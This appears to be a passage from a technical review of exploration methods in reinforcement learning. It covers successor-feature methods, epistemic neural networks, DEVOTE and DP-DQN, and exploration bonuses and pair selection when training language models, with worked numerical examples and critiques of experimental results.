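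These results show that the method works with images, but they are weaker evidence that it explores better. Five of the 49 games are on a common list of hard-exploration games. Successor Uncertainties beat Bootstrapped DQN in two of them, scoring 1,422 points against 213 in Venture and 684 against 286 in Gravitar. It was behind by a tenth of a point in Freeway and far behind in Private Eye, with 133 against 1,813. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, while Bootstrapped DQN scored 100. Most of its advantage therefore comes from games in which random actions already find rewards. Some of that advantage may be due to other design features, such as the extra losses or an output layer that separates the average value of a state from the differences between actions.

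### The zero on Montezuma's Revenge

Janz and colleagues suggest that multi-step updates would help most on the hardest games, as they did for the uncertainty Bellman equation in a longer run on Montezuma's Revenge. An earlier method based on successor features points to another possible cause.

*Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2018) used successor features to measure novelty. If the agent's estimates of future visits start at zero, their sum is small in a state it has rarely seen. With more visits, the sum rises towards 1/(1 − γ), which is the same for every state. The agent receives a bonus of 1 divided by the current sum, so the bonus is large in unfamiliar states.

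The paper explains the bonus by analysing a version of the successor representation that includes one imaginary transition out of each state. It shows that the total of this representation is related to the number of visits n by a term γ/(n + 1). The bound is very loose when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.95, the upper and lower limits are about 18 apart, while the term that depends on n is never more than 0.95. The experiments are better evidence. In the RiverSwim chain, the bonus raised the average return of a standard TD method from about 25,000 to 1.2 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 1,395 on average after 100 million frames, compared with 0 for the same kind of network without the bonus.

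The bonus from Machado and colleagues relies on the agent not having finished learning ψ and does not account for uncertainty about which features bring reward, whereas Successor Uncertainties treats ψ as fully learned and models uncertainty only in the reward weights.

Machado and colleagues also trained their network to predict the next frame of the game, because without rewards it might learn useless features. When they removed this task, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge fell from 1,395 to 100. Janz and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no such task. But while every reward is 0, the three losses can become very small if every state and action has the same features and ŵ is zero. Scaling φ to length 1 stops the features from vanishing but not from becoming identical. Every draw of w would then give all actions about the same value, and the agent would have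 no reason to go anywhere in particular. Janz and colleagues don't report whether this happened, so it is only a possible explanation.

### What the method leaves out

Despite its name, Successor Uncertainties does not model uncertainty about successor states, as another reviewer of Janz and colleagues complained. It treats observed transition frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose the agent has learned that room A is empty and room B holds a reward of 10. It tries a new door once and arrives in A. Successor Uncertainties then predicts that the door always leads to A, so no draw can make the agent try it again to reach B. PSRL with a Dirichlet(1, 1) prior still gives B a mean probability of 1/3, so the expected reward from trying the door again is about 3.3.

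This does no harm when every action always has the same result, as in the tree and the chain, because one try is then enough. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) also tested the method on a deep-sea problem with randomness, where its performance collapsed, as one would expect from an agent that relies too heavily on its first few transitions. The claim that Successor Uncertainties satisfies policy matching is likewise true only for a belief in which the observed transition frequencies are certain.

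The single reference policy causes a different problem. Suppose a draw in the deep-sea chain of length 20 contains the treasure, and the reference policy moves at random. After a first move to the right, this policy makes the remaining 19 with a probability of about one in 524,000, so the treasure adds only 0.000002 to the value of that move, less than the 0.0005 penalty for making it. The greedy policy for this draw therefore turns left, whereas PSRL would follow the best policy for the draw and reach the treasure. Successor Uncertainties still solves the chain in experiments, presumably because unexplored squares lead its reference policy to move right. No theorem guarantees this, and Janz and colleagues expect that a better reference policy, or a distribution over policies, would improve the method.

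The features also change during training. The matrix Σ_w records how often the agent has seen each combination of features, but once the network changes, the same entries refer to different features. Janz and colleagues therefore gradually reduce the weight of old data. On Atari, an observation's weight halves after about 69,000 further observations. This also makes the agent forget things it had learned correctly, and someone has to choose the decay rate.

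### Later methods built on successor features

Few researchers have tested Successor Uncertainties directly since 2020. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* mentions it alongside the uncertainty Bellman equation as a method that carries uncertainty back recursively, but does not include it in its experiments. Researchers have kept using the binary tree more than the method. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* calls the tree a well-known benchmark and uses it for a comparison with Bootstrapped DQN.

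Several newer methods address its limits. In *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023), the agent tracks uncertainty about both the reward weights and the matrix that predicts the next features. Both uncertainties contribute to the variance of a Q-value, so an agent that had tried the door in the example above only once would still be unsure where it leads.

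*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) goes further and explores without rewards. The agent receives its task only after exploring, so it has to learn where many different policies lead. Its network represents future visits as the product of two parts, one for the current state and policy and one for the state the agent might reach. An ensemble supplies several versions of the first part, and the agent follows the policy whose value estimates vary most across the ensemble. All members share the second part because, if each had its own, their first parts could differ by a rotation even when their predictions were identical. In simulated control tasks, the agent needed considerably less data than with other exploration methods. But it chooses one policy at a time and ignores correlations between the uncertainties of different policies.

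Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from an agent that has already learned, without rewards, a policy and its successor features for every possible set of reward weights z. When it meets a new task, the agent has to discover the true weights from the rewards it receives. At each step it picks the z with the largest value of

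ψ(s; z)ᵀŵ + √b · √(ψ(s; z)ᵀΣ_wψ(s; z))

where b sets the amount of optimism. The second square root is the standard deviation that Successor Uncertainties gives to a Q-value, here used as a bonus for a whole policy. Because the agent has successor features for many policies, it doesn't depend on a single reference policy.

On a nine-by-nine grid with noisy rewards, the agent was following the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps. Bagot and colleagues have not tested it on anything larger. They prove that the regret is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the way, but they do not prove how fast that sum grows. The agent also explores only what its features describe. When the features recorded only which of nine regions the agent was in, it never visited the corners of a region, so it could have missed a reward there.

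## Keeping value uncertainty reliable in deep networks

By 2019, ensembles with random prior networks and Successor Uncertainties could both explore deeply in small test environments, but neither was dependable in larger ones. Ensembles multiply the computation needed for training, and Successor Uncertainties scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers have since looked for ways to represent uncertainty about values with less computation, and have tried to explain why estimates that work on a grid fail in large networks.

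### A random index as an extra input

An ensemble of ten networks is equivalent to a single function with an extra input z, a number from 1 to 10 that selects a member. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) generalises this idea. An epistemic neural network computes f(x, z), where x is the ordinary input and z is a random index, for example a list of normal random numbers. The spread of the outputs over z measures the network's uncertainty about x. Fixing z gives one complete function of x, so the network can represent the correlations between values that posterior sampling needs.

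Suppose a network gives a drawing a 50% chance of being labelled "rabbit" and a 50% chance of "duck". People may disagree about the drawing, or they may all agree on a label that the network has too little data to predict. Two people would give the same label with probability 50% in the first case, if people label at random, and 100% in the second. A probability for several outcomes together is called a joint prediction. Osband and colleagues prove that a network can predict individual outcomes well and still support decisions no better than guessing, whereas good joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions.

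Their cheap way to get joint predictions is the epinet, a small network added to a large one:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z) + p(φ(x), z)

Here μ is the large network, φ(x) are features from its last hidden layer, σ is a small trainable network and p is a fixed random prior. Training σ does not change φ. On ImageNet, adding an epinet to a trained network gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, and the trained network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two networks from the ensemble. Part of the prior in that experiment took the image as input, so the prior could still differ between two images with the same features.

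*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea to Q-learning. The agent draws one z before each episode and acts greedily on the resulting Q function. A bandit problem shows why joint predictions matter. Of 1,000 actions, 999 give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the last gives that reward either always or never, with equal probability. Every action therefore has a 50% chance of giving a reward on the next play. An agent with only these separate predictions has to pick at random and needs 1,000 plays on average to try the last action. Exact Thompson sampling needs about two, because in half its draws the last action always gives a reward.

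The experiments compared six kinds of network on a bandit with 1,000 actions and rewards generated by a random neural network. A network's performance in the bandit had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of its joint predictions on a separate test, but −0.01 with the quality of its individual predictions. The exact figure means little with so few kinds of network, but the same pattern appeared in a suite of small reinforcement learning tasks. Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior networks consistently solved large deep-sea problems, and the epinet used far less computation. The epinet was somewhat sensitive to the scale of its prior, which the researchers set for each environment from 100 steps of random play.

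### Uncertainty that vanishes between data points

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone and colleagues identified three problems that cause such networks to break down when they represent values. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, combines a remedy for each.

The first problem already appears in ordinary regression. As in the earlier ensembles, the output is a trainable part f(x, z) plus a fixed prior g(x, z), which training cancels wherever there are data. Elsewhere, the uncertainty depends on the shape of g. In a one-dimensional test, the usual priors, small random networks, were almost straight lines. Two points determine a straight line, so an f that cancels such a prior on both sides of a gap in the data tends to cancel it inside the gap too. The outputs for different z then agree where there are no data.

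DEVOTE uses a prior with more variation, a sum of m random waves:

g(x, z) = √(2/m) · [cos(ω₁·x + b₁) + … + cos(ωₘ·x + bₘ)]

Each z has its own random frequencies ω and shifts b. If the frequencies are normally distributed with standard deviation 1/ℓ, the prior's values at two inputs a distance d apart have a correlation of about exp(−d²/2ℓ²). This formula is called a kernel, and ℓ is its length scale. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3, so cancelling the prior at one point leaves it almost unchanged three units away. With ℓ = 7.5, the correlation at distance 3 is still 0.92.

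On eight standard regression datasets, the researchers hid the middle third of the data and checked whether the networks were more uncertain there. The score is the probability that a badly predicted hidden point gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar point. It averaged 0.84 with the new prior at ℓ = 0.25, 0.75 with the usual prior and 0.73 for an ensemble without priors. But the ensemble's uncertainty correlated best with the size of the errors, at 0.30 against 0.18 for the new prior. The new prior is better at marking unfamiliar inputs, which is useful for exploration, but worse than the ensemble at ranking predictions by error.

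### How the prior leaks into the reward

TD learning causes the second problem. If Q(s, a, z) = f(s, a, z) + g(s, a, z), the error that training tries to reduce is

r + γ[f(s′, a′, z) + g(s′, a′, z)] − [f(s, a, z) + g(s, a, z)]

Only f can change, so one can collect the fixed terms into a single number:

r̃ + γf(s′, a′, z) − f(s, a, z), where r̃ = r + γg(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z)

The trainable network therefore learns from r̃, which is the real reward plus a difference between two random numbers. Suppose the reward is 0 and γ is 0.9. If g is 0.5 now and −1 at the next step, then r̃ is −1.4. If both values of g had the opposite sign, r̃ would be +1.4.

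*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) derives the same expression separately. It also shows that the discounted false rewards along a path add up to −g(s, a), because each later value of g appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a fixed policy, a perfectly trained f would therefore equal the true value minus g, and Q would be correct. During training, however, the prior adds variance to the targets, which grows with the square of the prior's scale. A small prior adds less variance but may not make the agent explore at all.

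DEVOTE divides the work among separate networks:

- **Base network b(s, a):** learns the value of the real rewards by ordinary TD learning, without the prior.
- **Corrector c(s, a, z):** learns to output −g(s, a, z) on the stored data. The leftover c + g is near zero for familiar actions and usually not for unfamiliar ones.
- **Residual network u(s, a, z):** learns γ(c + g + u) at the next state and action, which carries later leftovers back to earlier states.

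The Q-value for index z is b + u + c + g. In the four-state chain, suppose γ is 0.9 and the leftover is 1 for an untried action in state 4 and 0 everywhere else. For a policy that moves right to state 4 and then takes that action, u is 0.73 for moving right from state 1. The base network's estimates stay the same.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the separation on a fixed policy for swinging up a pole on a cart, comparing the estimated values with simulated returns. Ordinary TD learning gave nearly uniform uncertainty and slightly overestimated the values. Separate networks gave low uncertainty in states the policy often visited and higher uncertainty elsewhere, and their values were closer to the simulated returns. In a harder task with a running cheetah, the separation improved both measures of uncertainty only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

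### Networks that stop adapting

Training targets keep changing during exploration. As the agent explores a region, its uncertainty there disappears, and the policy must then direct it elsewhere. Neural networks trained for a long time on changing targets can become hard to retrain, an effect called loss of plasticity. One symptom is a growing number of dormant neurons, whose activity stays far below the average for their layer.

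DEVOTE counters this by periodically mixing fresh random weights into the old ones:

new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights + λ × random weights

With λ = 0.5, the usual setting, each weight moves halfway to a random value. The algorithm does this only to the residual network and the exploration policy, so the agent keeps what it has learned about real rewards.

In a U-shaped maze without rewards, stronger resets led the agent to visit more of the maze. In example runs, the agent without resets stayed near its starting corridor, while the agent with λ = 0.5 had moved into the other corridor by 500,000 steps. Dormant neurons explain only part of the difference, because a moderate reset removed nearly all of them but the agent still explored too little.

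### Results and ablations

The main experiments used five random seeds and four comparison methods. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, explores by varying its actions randomly. The other three add random network distillation, Thompson sampling with an ensemble of prior networks, or, in SOMBRL, a bonus for uncertainty in a learned model of the environment.

| Environment | Task | Steps | ℓ | DEVOTE's result |
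|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea, 50 by 50 | Visit new squares | 500,000 | 1 | Level with the best |
| Spiral maze | Visit new positions | 5 million | 1 | Best |
| Cheetah | Reach new velocities | 5 million | 7.5 | Best |
| Ant in a maze | Walk around a wall to a goal | 40 million | 7.5 | Best |
| Robot arm | Lift a cube and carry it to a target | 40 million | 1 | Best |

The first three tasks had no rewards. In the last two, a frequent small reward helped the agent learn to walk towards the goal or lift the cube, but an agent that followed only this reward got stuck. The ant, for example, had to turn away from the goal to get around the wall and collect a single reward of 2,500. Among the other methods, only random network distillation solved that maze, but with the robot arm it reached fewer cube positions than plain SAC.

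Removing one component at a time showed that more than one remedy contributed to the results. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored part keeps moving. The kernel prior and the separate networks mattered more for the cheetah. The kernel prior made little difference in the deep-sea problem because each square has its own input code, so almost any random prior can distinguish the squares.

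The comparison favours DEVOTE because the researchers chose ℓ for each environment after a trial run of four values, but describe no similar search for the other methods. The choice of ℓ strongly affected coverage in the spiral maze and cheetah environments. All the inputs were also short lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds. The kernel depends on the distance between inputs, which is a poor measure of similarity for images.

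### A bonus in place of a sampled value function

The best version of DEVOTE uses optimism instead of sampling a value function, so it can work without correlated draws. It replaces each leftover c + g with its absolute value before carrying it back, averages over z and adds the result to the base value. In the chain, leftovers of +1 and −1 now both raise the value of moving right from state 1 by 0.73, so the agent always moves right to explore. Carrying back absolute values gave better exploration than carrying back signed ones in the spiral maze and for the cheetah.

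This result works against the purpose of the uncertainty Bellman equation, which O'Donoghue and colleagues designed to avoid adding standard deviations along a path, because absolute values add up in much the same way. If 100 steps have independent normal leftovers with standard deviation 1, their signed sum has a standard deviation of 10, while their absolute values add up to about 80 on average. DEVOTE's bonus is therefore a useful signal of where to go but not a calibrated measure of uncertainty about value. It also resembles a novelty bonus, because the leftovers depend on which inputs the agent has visited and not on the rewards it found. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe random network distillation as a simple case of their method with a single prior.

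The weak results for Thompson sampling don't show which of the two approaches is better. The Thompson sampling agent used the usual priors and had neither separate networks nor resets, and no agent in the experiments combined all three remedies with sampling one z per episode. The agent also had little time to learn the deep-sea problem, since 500,000 steps are only 10,000 episodes.

VBE, an agent by Wahab and colleagues, is a closer comparison. It also learns a bonus separately from the ordinary Q-values. It draws random functions fᵢ(s, a) and trains a second network for each by TD learning, with fᵢ(s, a) − γfᵢ(s′, a′) as the reward. The correct value function for this reward is fᵢ itself, by the cancellation described above, so the agent can measure the network's error exactly. The bonus is the largest error across the functions. It is high for an action the agent has never tried, whereas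 an ordinary novelty reward raises an action's value only after the agent has taken it.

In a 50-by-50 deep-sea grid without rewards, VBE visited all 1,275 reachable squares within 10,000 episodes, even with only one random function. An ensemble with prior networks covered grids of size 30 and 35 but not the larger ones. When VBE learned the random functions by direct regression, its bonus shrank too soon and it explored less, which is good evidence for carrying uncertainty back through TD learning. VBE also did better than the ensemble in all six Atari games tested, but only about as well as random network distillation overall. These results favour a separate bonus over the standard ensemble, but they can't show whether the advantage comes from optimism or from keeping the prior out of the Q-values.

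### Sampling from invented data

Vashishtha argues for sampling without an explicit bonus. DP-DQN, the agent that solved the 20-by-20 deep-sea problem with one network, places its prior on the data. The prior is a Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet belief used in PSRL to an unlimited set of possible outcomes. Here each outcome is a complete transition, with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Two things define the process: a distribution F₀ that generates invented transitions, and a number α that sets their weight. After n real transitions, the average of the agent's belief is

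n/(α + n) × (observed data) + α/(α + n) × F₀

The agent draws one hypothesis for an episode by giving random weights to real and invented transitions and training its network on the mixture. Because the prior consists of the invented transitions, no prior term enters the targets for real ones.

The exact formula gives the invented transitions too little weight here. With α = 3 and 100,000 stored transitions, their weight would be 0.003%, even if the stored transitions were all repeated failures. DP-DQN therefore replaces n with a count that grows with the size of the TD errors. It also trains for only a few steps before each episode (ten on the 20-by-20 grid), starting from the previous network. Its draws only roughly approximate posterior samples, and no regret bound covers them.

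On N-by-N deep-sea grids up to 50 by 50, DP-DQN's learning time grew roughly as N^1.45, and the largest grid took 1,925 episodes on average. The 20-by-20 grid took it about 5 seconds of computing, compared with over 100 for an ensemble with prior networks. Results on other tasks were more mixed. DP-DQN took 27 episodes in RiverSwim, compared with 7 for PSRL, and 17 in a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, compared with 15 for a bootstrapped ensemble. It had far lower regret than the ensemble on a chain of ten states, but there the invented rewards averaged 1 for the correct action and 0 for the wrong one, so the correct action was already built into the prior.

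Vashishtha also varied the invented rewards, which shows how much of the exploration comes from sampling alone:

| Invented rewards | Average | Deep sea | RiverSwim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | Solved at N = 20 | Solved |
| Normal | 0 | Never solved at N = 20 | Solved |
| Largest of ten normal draws | 1.54 | Solved at N = 20 | Not reported |
| Normal, shifted down | −1 | Failed at N = 10 | Stuck in 80% of runs |

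Random variation around zero was enough in RiverSwim, but the 20-by-20 deep-sea problem needed invented rewards that were positive on average. This is possibly because 50 invented transitions cover at most 50 of the 800 combinations of square and action, so neutral rewards rarely make a whole route look good. Taking the largest of ten draws fits this pattern because it turns a neutral prior into an optimistic one. DP-DQN doesn't use an explicit bonus, but on this problem it relies on optimism as much as DEVOTE does.

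The two methods have not been tested on the same task. DP-DQN also needs someone to specify what a possible state looks like. On a grid it can pick a random square, but random pixels would not resemble a frame of an Atari game. Its experiments include no task with images.

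## Exploration in training language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Long texts rarely repeat, so visit counts are no use. But the model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its random samples are mostly sensible attempts. The usual training methods rely on this random sampling for all their exploration.

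### How training narrows the answers

To train a model on mathematics, researchers have it sample several responses to each question. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A common training method, GRPO, then computes an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

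Researchers measure the effect on variety with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over questions. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose one model answers each of two questions correctly 10% of the time, while another always gets the first right and the second wrong. The first model has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@32 of 97%, while the second scores 50% on both. Training tends to move a model towards the second pattern. It raises pass@1 but often lowers pass@k for large k.

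Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tracked this loss during training. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, on an easy set of 7,500 questions and a medium set of 3,840. They counted the questions each model had solved at least once and compared this with the count from the same number of samples from the original model. Training solved more questions than sampling from the original model at first, but eventually solved fewer.

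As the model concentrates on one answer to each question it has solved, it also gives fewer distinct answers to those it hasn't, because all questions share the same network. If it learned about each question separately, its answers to an unsolved question would not change, since that question provides no reward signal.

### A bonus for rare answers

The number of possible responses is astronomical, but Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average, even with many samples. They could therefore count the number of times, N, that the model had given each answer and add a bonus proportional to 1/√N, as in UCB1. When no response to a question is correct, only this bonus distinguishes one response from another.

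The bonus helped both models solve more of the training questions, but it did not reliably improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suggest this is because a checker always gives the same result for the same answer, so one try removes all the uncertainty. The 1/√N bonus instead shrinks like the error in an average of N noisy rewards, as in a bandit problem. If questions were independent, the model should never repeat a wrong answer, yet after nine tries the bonus for it is still a third of its initial size. The bonus counteracts the loss of variety, but it also rewards answers the checker has already rejected.

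They therefore subtracted a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer seen once gets 0.5, one seen four times gets 0, and one seen 100 times gets −0.4. They used 0.5 for the medium questions and 1 for the easy ones. With a constant of 1, the term could only penalise repetition. They also switched the term off whenever every response in a group was correct, because it would have penalised the model for repeating the right answer.

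A second method ignores earlier batches and penalises an answer in proportion to how many other responses in the current batch share it. This aims at variety when people use the model, whereas the count-based bonus aims at trying new answers over the course of training. A model can do well by one measure and badly by the other. For example, it could avoid the batch penalty by giving the same eight distinct wrong answers in every batch, or receive the full count-based bonus for eight copies of one rare answer.

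The table shows pass@1 and pass@32 at the end of training, in percent, averaged over four sets of competition questions and three runs.

| Method | Llama, easy | Llama, medium | Qwen, easy | Qwen, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| 1/√N | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| 1/√N minus a constant | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
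| Batch penalty | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The plain bonus helped Llama but lowered Qwen's pass@1. Subtracting a constant raised pass@1 in all four columns and pass@32 in three, and the batch penalty raised every figure. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 3.4 points.

Part of the gain comes from a slower decline late in training. On the medium questions, Llama's pass@32 without a bonus fell from 47.4% at its best checkpoint to 36.2% at the end. With the bonus minus a constant, it fell from 44.8% to 39.3%.

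It is also unclear why the constant helps. Song and colleagues note that subtracting the same number from every response's signal doesn't change the average direction of training. The improvement may come from less noise in small batches, or from switching the term off when all responses are correct.

Another experiment used 996 questions that Llama had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Exploration helped most on these questions, increasing both the number solved and the number of distinct answers tried, but training on them did not meaningfully improve test results with any method.

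Their theoretical analysis treats each of K possible responses as a bandit arm. These responses lead to only m answers, and the reward depends only on the answer. If the learner can't tell which untried responses lead to an answer it has already seen, it may still need on the order of K tries. If seeing an answer once lets it recognise every response that leads there, its regret over T rounds is of order √(mT ln T), as if there were only m arms. A real model is somewhere in between, so the value of counting answers depends on how well it generalises from one line of reasoning to another.

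### Novelty in the model's own features

Counting answers is impractical for tasks such as programming, where two correct programs may have no line in common. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a bonus from the model's internal features, using the uncertainty measure from linear bandits, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. For each response, φ is the average of the network's last hidden layer over all tokens, compressed to 512 numbers. Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the responses chosen so far. Each choice lowers the bonus for responses with similar features, so the algorithm next picks one with different features.

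Tuyls and colleagues first tested this without any training. The model generated a large pool of responses to each question, and the algorithm chose which ones to send to the checker. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the algorithm made checking over 50% more efficient on two sets of mathematics questions, a programming test and a number puzzle. This reduces calls to the checker but not computing time, because the model still has to generate the whole pool.

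The method is therefore most useful when checking is expensive, as with new proteins that need laboratory tests. In a trial with a protein model, the algorithm found a plausible sequence after 6.7 checks on average, compared with 240.3 for random choice. The checks used scores from a program that predicts protein structure, so the trial doesn't show how many of the proteins would work in a laboratory.

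The bonus did not improve weak models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B and sometimes made them worse, probably because their features are less informative. It also didn't help when the researchers made sampling much more random. This produces incoherent responses, which look novel but are rarely correct, and the bonus steers the algorithm toward them, much as a noisy television attracts an agent that seeks surprise.

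Tuyls and colleagues then added the bonus to the reward in GRPO and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 competition, the new model's pass@80 matched the pass@256 of ordinary GRPO, so it needed about a third as many samples. Across three tests, ordinary GRPO needed 3.2 to 13.4 times as many samples as the new model. The new model's responses were also less likely under the original model, which suggests that training had done more than reinforce the answers that were already most likely.

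During training, however, the algorithm resets Σ for every batch, so the bonus measures how much the current responses differ from one another and does not account for earlier attempts. In this respect it is more like the batch penalty than a confidence bound.

In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) score sets of responses by multiplying their average reward by a measure of diversity. They object to adding any bonus to the reward, because a response can then score well by being either correct or just unusual. They use a second language model to group responses by strategy. Suppose diversity is the number of different strategies divided by the number of responses. Four correct responses that share one strategy score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, while four responses with different strategies, two of them correct, score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Four incorrect responses score 0, even if their strategies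 all differ.

A wrong response can still gain credit if it makes a partly successful set more varied. Orney and colleagues report improvements in pass@k of up to 20% on mathematics tests. But if every sampled response to a question is wrong, every set scores zero and the model learns nothing from it. A bonus added to the score would still reward new attempts at these questions, where exploration matters most.

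### Choosing what to ask people

No program can check whether a response is helpful or well written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score R, so that the first response wins with probability

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

The language model then trains on these scores. Each comparison takes a person's time, so the choice of pairs matters. The standard practice is to show two random samples.

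Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used an epistemic neural network, here an ensemble of ten small networks, to represent uncertainty about the scores. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 candidate responses. The researchers compared several ways of choosing two of them, including these:

- **Double Thompson sampling** draws one network and takes its favourite response, then draws again until it finds a network with a different favourite.
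- **Infomax** takes the pair for which the networks disagree most about which response will win.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many comparisons to match the level random pairs reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it wastes comparisons on responses that can't be the best. If two responses are both clearly poor but the networks differ on which is worse, infomax may still select that pair. Double Thompson sampling selects only responses that at least one network rates highest, unless repeated draws fail to produce a second one.

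The choices in the experiment came from a reward model rather than from people. The reward model was built on a larger language model and trained on earlier human comparisons.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, had proposed a rule that weighs the information an action provides against its cost. The agent chooses a probability for each action so as to minimise

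(expected regret)² / (expected information gain)

The information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief about which action is best. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability that each action is best. It is zero when the agent is certain, and ln 10, or about 2.30, when ten actions are equally likely to be best.

Suppose one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, with each equally likely to be the rewarding one. An eleventh action always gives 0 but reveals which of the ten gives 1.

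| Action | Expected regret | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten | 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| The eleventh | 1 | 2.30 | 0.43 |

Information-directed sampling takes the eleventh action once, loses 1 unit of reward and makes no mistakes after that. Thompson sampling never takes the eleventh action, because it can't be the best one, and tries the others one by one, losing 4.5 units on average. An optimistic agent doesn't take it either, because the action is known to give no reward.

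The regret is squared because this leads to a general bound. If the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, the squared regret of each step is at most Γ times the information gained in that step. The total information gained can't exceed the initial entropy H, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total expected regret over T steps is at most √(ΓHT). The ratio for this method is never higher than for Thompson sampling, so bounds proved this way for Thompson sampling also apply to this method.

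The rule also counts only information about the best action, so learning which of two poor responses is worse would have no value. This avoids the problem Dwaracherla and colleagues suspected in infomax. However, information gain is often hard to compute, and Russo and Van Roy describe the method as a design principle rather than a ready-made algorithm.

### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) call their approach in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* information-directed, but it doesn't compute this ratio. A nine-billion-parameter language model generates 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks with fixed random priors predicts which response in each pair will be chosen, and the algorithm requests feedback on the pair whose predictions vary most across the ensemble. This is the infomax rule, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling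 two years earlier.

Two differences from the 2024 experiments may explain why it does well here, although the new experiments don't include double Thompson sampling. In 2024 the language model never changed, so poor candidates kept appearing. Asghari and colleagues update both the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices, and the candidates improve during training. They also train the reward model's underlying layers, which were frozen in 2024, so the choices can improve the features it relies on.

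Their algorithm matched ordinary offline training on 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000. In offline training, all the choices compare responses from the original model, and the language model learns from them only after they have all been collected. An online version that picked pairs at random also did much better than offline training, so exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in choices. The online versions also needed a small positive amount added to each training signal, because their performance collapsed after a while without it.

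Asghari and colleagues project that their method would need a million choices to match offline training with a billion. The projection extends fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 choices in the experiment. Those choices again came from a simulator, this time based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the experiment did not measure how many fewer labels the method would need from real people.

### Language models that carry out PSRL

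In the work described so far, researchers add exploration to the training of a language model. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, leave the model unchanged and use it to run posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). They give three copies of a model separate jobs:

1. The first reads a written description of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and produces one specific hypothesis about the environment.
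2. The second chooses actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
3. After the episode, the third revises the description to take account of what happened.

Exploration comes from the algorithm, as in ordinary PSRL, and none of the prompts includes an instruction to explore. But the beliefs can be about anything that words can describe.

In a bandit problem with five arms, where one arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%, the agent had lower regret over 100 plays than exact Thompson sampling. This result comes from only 20 runs and depended on making the first model's output more random than usual. With less randomness, the model tended to produce hypotheses that favoured whichever arm had done best so far, so the agent behaved almost greedily.

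PSRL needed fewer attempts on two puzzles than three other designs for language-model agents, including one that writes advice to itself after each failure. In the first puzzle, the agent had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits, with 720 possibilities and feedback on each digit. The second was the word game Wordle, where the best of the other designs was not significantly better than PSRL with GPT-4o, even when it used a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

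The agent did less well on a customer service task, in which it had to find the cause of a customer's problem within 20 questions or suggestions. GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes and sometimes left out the real one. The agent couldn't find the real cause by sampling from a belief that excluded it, and it had no clear advantage over the other designs. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure that the list included the real cause, the agent did far better than the other designs.

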